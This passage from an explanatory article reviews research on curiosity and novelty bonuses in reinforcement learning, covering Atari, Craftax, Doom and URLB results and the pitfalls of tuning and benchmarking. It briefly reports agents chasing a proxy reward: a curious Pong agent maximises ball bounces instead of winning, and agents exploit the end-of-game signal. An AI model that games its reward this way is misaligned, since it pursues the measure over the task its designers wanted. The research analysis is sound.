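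On 25 simulated movement tasks, where agents received measurements of the body's joints instead of images, many of the rewards led to controllers that matched an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the agents learned from images, and the best reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Several rewards that had beaten random exploration on the movement tasks did no better than it in Craftax.

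The ranking of rewards changed too. Ensemble disagreement, Conditional Information Gain and a reward called Never Give Up were among the best on the movement tasks, while plain prediction error did very well in Craftax. Curiosity rewards generally worked best with a world model that learned its features by reconstructing each observation, but in Craftax, empowerment and related rewards worked better with models that did not.

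Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall. But they define curiosity broadly enough to include Random Network Distillation, which measures novelty, so their result doesn't show whether agents should seek novelty or information gain.

In another test, the agents kept their world models and practised a task for a limited time. The next table gives their average gain over starting from nothing, across nine settings, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score.

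| Intrinsic reward | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| Proto-RL (distance from earlier situations, in specially learned features) | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up (recent novelty times lifelong novelty) | 23.8% |
| Random Network Distillation | 20.1% |
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7% |
| Prediction error in inverse-model features | 12.8% |
| Distance from earlier situations, in simpler features | −1.7% |

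The first and last rewards are based on the same idea, yet their results differ by more than 27 percentage points. Keller and colleagues warn that the methods differ in several ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature. This limitation comes from moving from 100 labelled states to a realistic agent.

The largest effect was in Craftax. After 5 million steps of exploration and 500,000 steps of practice, an agent with Never Give Up scored 15.8. An agent that had only the practice scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. Keller and colleagues describe this as a 6.2-fold saving in task steps, and they note that the figure excludes exploration. With exploration included, the curious agent used 5.5 million steps, more than the other agent would have needed. Some of its advantage may also come simply from having more data. Exploration on this scale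 saves steps only if the same world model can serve several tasks, though it may still be worthwhile for one task if practice takes much more time or money than exploration.

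## Do curiosity rewards help agents with tasks?

Most designers who add a curiosity reward do so only to improve the agent's performance on a task. Much of the evidence comes from Atari games, where the task reward is the game score. The usual alternative to curiosity is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best.

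### Early results

*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested prediction-error bonuses on 14 Atari games that had been difficult for earlier agents. Agents with the bonuses learned significantly faster than ε-greedy ones. In one game, the agent's model was bad at predicting the effects of resurfacing, so resurfacing earned a high bonus and the agent learned to do it at the right time. But when the scene changed sharply, the model couldn't adapt quickly, and nearly every situation earned the same bonus.

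A year later, pseudo-counts gave a much more striking result in Montezuma's Revenge. A player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to a door to leave the first of the 24 rooms on the opening level. Most published agents scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues trained the same agent with and without a pseudo-count bonus. After 50 million frames, the agent without the bonus had reached two rooms, while the agent with it had reached 15 and averaged 2,461 points. After 100 million frames, the average with the bonus was 3,439.

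Pathak and colleagues tested the Intrinsic Curiosity Module on a nine-room map in the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest within 2,100 steps. Starting 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, the curious agent learned to reach it every time, while the same agent without curiosity never did. VIME, the method based on information gain, reached it 46% of the time on average, but that figure came from another team's experiments with a different learning algorithm. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three training runs. Pathak and colleagues also tried random numbers as the intrinsic reward, but none of those agents reached the vest, so the reward had to be related to what the agent observed.

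In 2018, Random Network Distillation set a new record on Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues compared it on six games with two versions of the same learner, one without a curiosity reward and one with a prediction-error reward. Most of the agents trained on 1.97 billion frames, which is over a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

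| Game | No curiosity | Prediction error | Random Network Distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Random Network Distillation made a large difference in three games and little or none in the other three. The prediction-error reward did worse than no curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge, even though points there are very rare. The test used sticky actions, meaning the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the door. It moved back and forth between two rooms, much as a curious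 agent keeps watching a noisy TV.

Even the best agents struggled with long plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the final room lies behind two doors. To save keys for those doors, an agent has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the intrinsic reward for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, so the agent only occasionally finished the level.

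### Playing for curiosity alone

In the study of 54 environments, agents never received the score as a reward. Those using inverse-model features beat random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those using fixed random features did almost as well, at 70%. In Super Mario Bros., Pathak and colleagues' agent learned to cross just over 30% of the first level on curiosity alone. Burda and colleagues' agent, which trained for much longer with 2,048 copies of the game running at once, discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses.

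Beating random play is a low standard, and some agents fell below it, for example in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The successes may also reflect how people design games. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lead players towards new things and reward them for getting there. In Breakout, the player scores by knocking out bricks with a ball. Each missing brick makes the pattern harder to predict, so a curious agent scores points without trying to. Few ordinary tasks reward novelty in this way. In a warehouse, for instance, most unfamiliar situations have nothing to do with the next order.

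In Pong, a curious agent's score levelled off while its games kept getting longer, because it was maximising the number of times the ball bounced instead of trying to win. When one curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

### Testing the bonuses on one agent

The early papers used different learning algorithms, amounts of training and game settings, so their scores don't show which bonus is best or how much of the improvement came from the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained it on 200 million frames with sticky actions. Each bonus was tuned on Montezuma's Revenge.

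Bonuses clearly helped in that game. The ε-greedy agent did poorly, while the others consistently reached 2,500 points and often went further. But the 2016 pseudo-counts did as well as the newer bonuses, reaching about 5,000. All the methods scored higher than in their original papers, mainly because Rainbow is a stronger learner than the agents those papers used.

The advantage mostly disappeared elsewhere. On five of the six games considered hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy, and in Gravitar ε-greedy was clearly better than the other methods. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that these games were considered hard because an older agent with ε-greedy exploration failed at them. A stronger agent can learn more from the few rewards it finds by chance, so later progress on these games may have had little to do with exploration.

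The bonuses did no better on games with frequent rewards. Pseudo-counts lowered the score in every such game except Seaquest, and the two newer bonuses only matched ε-greedy. The most consistent method across all the games was NoisyNets, which adds adjustable noise to the agent's network and has no intrinsic reward.

This doesn't contradict the results for Random Network Distillation, because the comparison used only a tenth as many frames. It also tested the bonus without the other techniques in the original paper, some of which were critical to its final score. One was a separate estimate of future intrinsic reward, which let the designers discount future points less heavily than future novelty. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for 37% of its value with a discount factor of 0.999, but for almost nothing with 0.99. Raising the factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score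 in Montezuma's Revenge. The table's agent without curiosity also had the higher factor, so that comparison is fair in this respect. Ali Taïga and colleagues expect that such techniques would help other bonuses too.

Bellemare and colleagues' own data show a similar pattern across a wider range of games. They added a pseudo-count bonus to a second learning algorithm, A3C, and reported results for 58 games with random action repeats. The bonus raised the score in 30 games, lowered it in 27 and made no difference in one. Some changes were very large.

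| Game | A3C | A3C with pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zaxxon | 121 | 7,956 |
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
| Enduro | 0 | 749 |
| Time Pilot | 7,417 | 3,816 |
| Up'n Down | 34,363 | 8,706 |
| H.E.R.O. | 32,613 | 15,077 |

How hard a game is to explore doesn't reliably predict whether the bonus will help. Bellemare and colleagues classed Kangaroo and Enduro as easy to explore and H.E.R.O. as hard. The largest gains came in games where A3C had learned almost nothing without the bonus, and the largest losses came in games where it was already scoring well.

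### How a bonus can slow learning

A novelty bonus can lower the score of an agent that is already doing well. Suppose the agent can earn 0.1 points a step by continuing with its task, or visit any of 1,000 places where it earns no points but receives a novelty bonus of β/√N on the Nth visit to each place. The agent looks only one step ahead. If β is 0.5, the bonus is at least 0.1 for the first 25 visits to each place, so the agent can spend 25,000 steps away from its task. Doubling β raises this to 100,000 steps.

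Some exploration would be sensible, because one of the places might give more reward than the task. Visiting each place once would be enough to find out. This takes 1,000 steps, and a β just above 0.1 would be enough to make the agent do it. The right β also depends on how much reward the task gives. If the task gave 1 point a step, a β of 0.5 would never distract the agent.

The simplest remedy is to let the bonus shrink, as count-based bonuses already do, but it can shrink too fast. When Bellemare and colleagues compared different forms of their bonus, 1/√N did best after 200 million frames. A bonus of 1/N did poorly, perhaps because it fell too abruptly. By the hundredth visit it is down to 1% of its first value, compared with 10% for 1/√N. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that if a bonus always stays below a constant divided by N, it can't guarantee nearly optimal behaviour after a reasonable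 amount of experience. Information gain has this kind of limit, with the pseudo-count in place of N, so Bellemare and colleagues conclude that rewarding immediate information gain leads to too little exploration.

A designer can also adjust the weight separately from the bonus. Random Network Distillation divides its reward by a running estimate of how much intrinsic returns vary. This keeps the reward on a similar scale across games, so one weight works in more of them, but it doesn't account for how much exploration each game needs. The reasoning models described earlier, which received a bonus for unfamiliar answers, did better than with ordinary training only when the designers reduced the weight over time.

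Another option is to separate exploration from scoring. In *When should agents explore?* (2021), the agent switches between periods of exploring and exploiting what it knows. A separate process scores the agent's best current behaviour, so exploring doesn't lower its score. This works for a video game, where failed attempts use only computing time, but a delivery robot's customers would still have to wait while it explored.

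### Other explanations for a gain

An agent may score higher with a bonus for reasons other than curiosity. For example, the designer may have tuned the bonus on the game used as the main evidence. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that results on Montezuma's Revenge didn't predict results on other hard games, so success there may partly reflect tuning. When Burda and colleagues added a prediction-error bonus to five games with sparse rewards without tuning its weight, the average score improved in four, but they saw no large difference overall.

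That experiment also had only three runs per game. In Venture, the average score with curiosity was 416, with a standard error of 416. Since scores can't be negative, the two figures can be equal only if two of the three runs scored zero, so the whole improvement came from one lucky run. Averages over more runs can also mislead. Burda and colleagues averaged five runs of Random Network Distillation on Montezuma's Revenge, then ran ten more with their best settings and got very different scores. They think a few early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, largely determine the score in this game, though changes to their code may also have contributed to the difference.

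The rest of the learning system can matter more than the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus scored 2,461 points with one learning algorithm after 50 million frames, but only 142 with A3C after 200 million. The A3C setup treated each lost life as the end of a game, and when Bellemare and colleagues turned this off, the score rose to 1,127. Their better-performing algorithm also used a modified method of learning from past rewards. Without that modification, the bonus still led the agent to explore more, but the agent's performance quickly deteriorated.

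The choice of baseline matters just as much. Early papers compared their bonuses with agents that scored almost zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues note that by 2018, other agents could reliably average about 2,500 without a special exploration method, roughly what pseudo-counts had achieved after 50 million frames. Some of those agents trained for much longer, so the bonus may have saved training time, but it was not the only way to reach that score. Rival curiosity methods can also be weak baselines. Hou and colleagues wrote their own version of Never Give Up because no official code existed, and stopped it after 50 million steps, when its score in Montezuma's Revenge was still zero. Never Give Up was among the best methods in Keller and colleagues' comparison of 24 rewards.

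An agent trained on a curiosity bonus can also learn about the task from the end-of-game signal, even if the designer didn't intend it. If the agent knows when a game ends, it may learn to stay alive, which brings a high score in games like Breakout. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can do well in such games without curiosity if it gets 1 point for every step it survives. They therefore removed the end-of-game signal from their 54 environments, and note that earlier studies had overlooked the problem.

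Many Atari games respond the same way every time unless the experimenter adds randomness, so an agent can succeed by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it. Go-Explore returned to promising places by restoring saved states of the game, which a physical robot cannot do. It then trained another agent to follow its best routes when the game was less predictable. The 2019 version averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. This result shows how much an agent gains from being able to return to the edge of what it has explored, but it isn't evidence that intrinsic rewards help.

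*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports the strongest Atari scores for a novelty bonus. Its method, RECODE, groups similar observations in a large memory and uses the groups to estimate how new an observation is. RECODE's average score over six runs was above human level on all eight games in the paper's hard-exploration set. The tests varied the start of each game but didn't use sticky actions, so the scores don't measure how well RECODE handles randomness later in a game.

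### Practice before the task

Curiosity may be more useful before an agent knows its task. *URLB* (the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged robot and robot arm. Each had four tasks, such as running, jumping or reaching for a point. An agent first had up to 2 million steps to explore on intrinsic reward alone, then 100,000 steps to learn a task. Scores are percentages of what an agent achieves after 2 million steps of training on the task itself.

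The eight intrinsic rewards included the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, ensemble disagreement and Random Network Distillation. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, and each result averaged ten runs. The best methods reached 40–70%. When agents received exact measurements of the body's position and movement, an agent that had never explored did about as well as most of the curious ones. Exploration helped more when agents learned from images, probably because it gave them time to learn useful features. Most methods still scored 20–50% lower with images than with exact measurements.

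More exploration often didn't help. When Laskin and colleagues grouped the methods by type and plotted performance against the length of the exploration phase, the curve was flat or fell in 9 of 18 cases. This may be because training on a task started from the exploring agent's behaviour. The longer an agent practises looking for new things, the more it may have to unlearn before it can stand still or walk in a straight line. Laskin and colleagues suggest that better ways of adapting to the task might help, but they didn't test any.

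Agents with a world model seem to benefit more from curiosity rewards. Sekar and colleagues found in 2020 that Plan2Explore could explore without task rewards, then use its world model to learn new tasks almost as well as an agent that received task rewards throughout. Keller and colleagues' results on simulated movement tasks also support this. A world model can predict the results of standing still even if the agent was never rewarded for it, whereas exploration habits are useful only if they resemble the task. But the studies differ in their tasks and learning algorithms, so they don't prove that the world model caused the greater benefit.

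The percentages in URLB also leave out the steps spent exploring. A curious agent used 2.1 million steps, 2 million for exploration and 100,000 for task training, to reach at most 70% of the score another agent reached with 2 million steps of task training. URLB has twelve tasks on three bodies, so four tasks can share each body's exploration, which lowers the total to 600,000 steps per task.

### Where curiosity pays in 2026

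Curiosity rewards help most clearly in tasks where the task's own rewards are so rare that an agent without curiosity almost never finds one, and where the agent meets new situations on the way to them. In such tasks, as in Doom and Venture, curiosity can allow some success where an agent would otherwise have none. Where ordinary exploration already finds rewards, adding curiosity usually doesn't improve results and may worsen them.

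Recent methods haven't removed this risk. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several exploration methods on three easy and three hard Atari games. One of them, ACB, settled on poor strategies in the easy games Pong and Q*bert. In the harder game Gravitar, it started slowly but later overtook the paper's own method. According to the paper, it is hard to work out exactly why an agent does well or badly in games this complex.

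Gains are larger in grid worlds where agents have to pass through rooms and use objects in the right order. Joseph and colleagues counted how often agents completed such tasks when they received only intrinsic reward. In a maze of seven rooms, their Conditional Information Gain agent succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. In a maze with obstructed doors, an agent that sought varied situations succeeded about twice as often as theirs. But only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore kept succeeding with a noisy TV, so the best reward depends on whether the task contains distractions, which a designer may not know in advance. These figures measure how often an agent reached the goal while exploring, not how quickly it would learn to reach it on purpose.

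Learning Progress Monitoring also did well with noise present, and it first reached meaningful scores in Montezuma's Revenge after 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for Random Network Distillation. The comparison measures speed, and it used far less training than Burda and colleagues did, so it doesn't show which method would eventually score higher.

The extra computation needed for curiosity rewards varies widely. Random Network Distillation needs one more pass through a neural network for each batch of experience, and adding pseudo-counts to A3C hardly changed the training time. Learning Progress Monitoring requires training a second network, and ensembles can require training many more; ACB's had 128 members. If an agent already has an ensemble, calculating Conditional Information Gain adds negligible computation.

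In practice, tuning the bonus's weight may take more computing time than any of these calculations. Each weight needs several full training runs, because one is too few to judge it by. Trying five weights with five runs each takes 25 times as much training as a single run with no bonus. If ordinary exploration can already solve the task, the designer could use that computing time to train the agent for longer. If random actions never reach the reward, longer training without a bonus may achieve nothing, so even a long search for the right bonus can be worthwhile.
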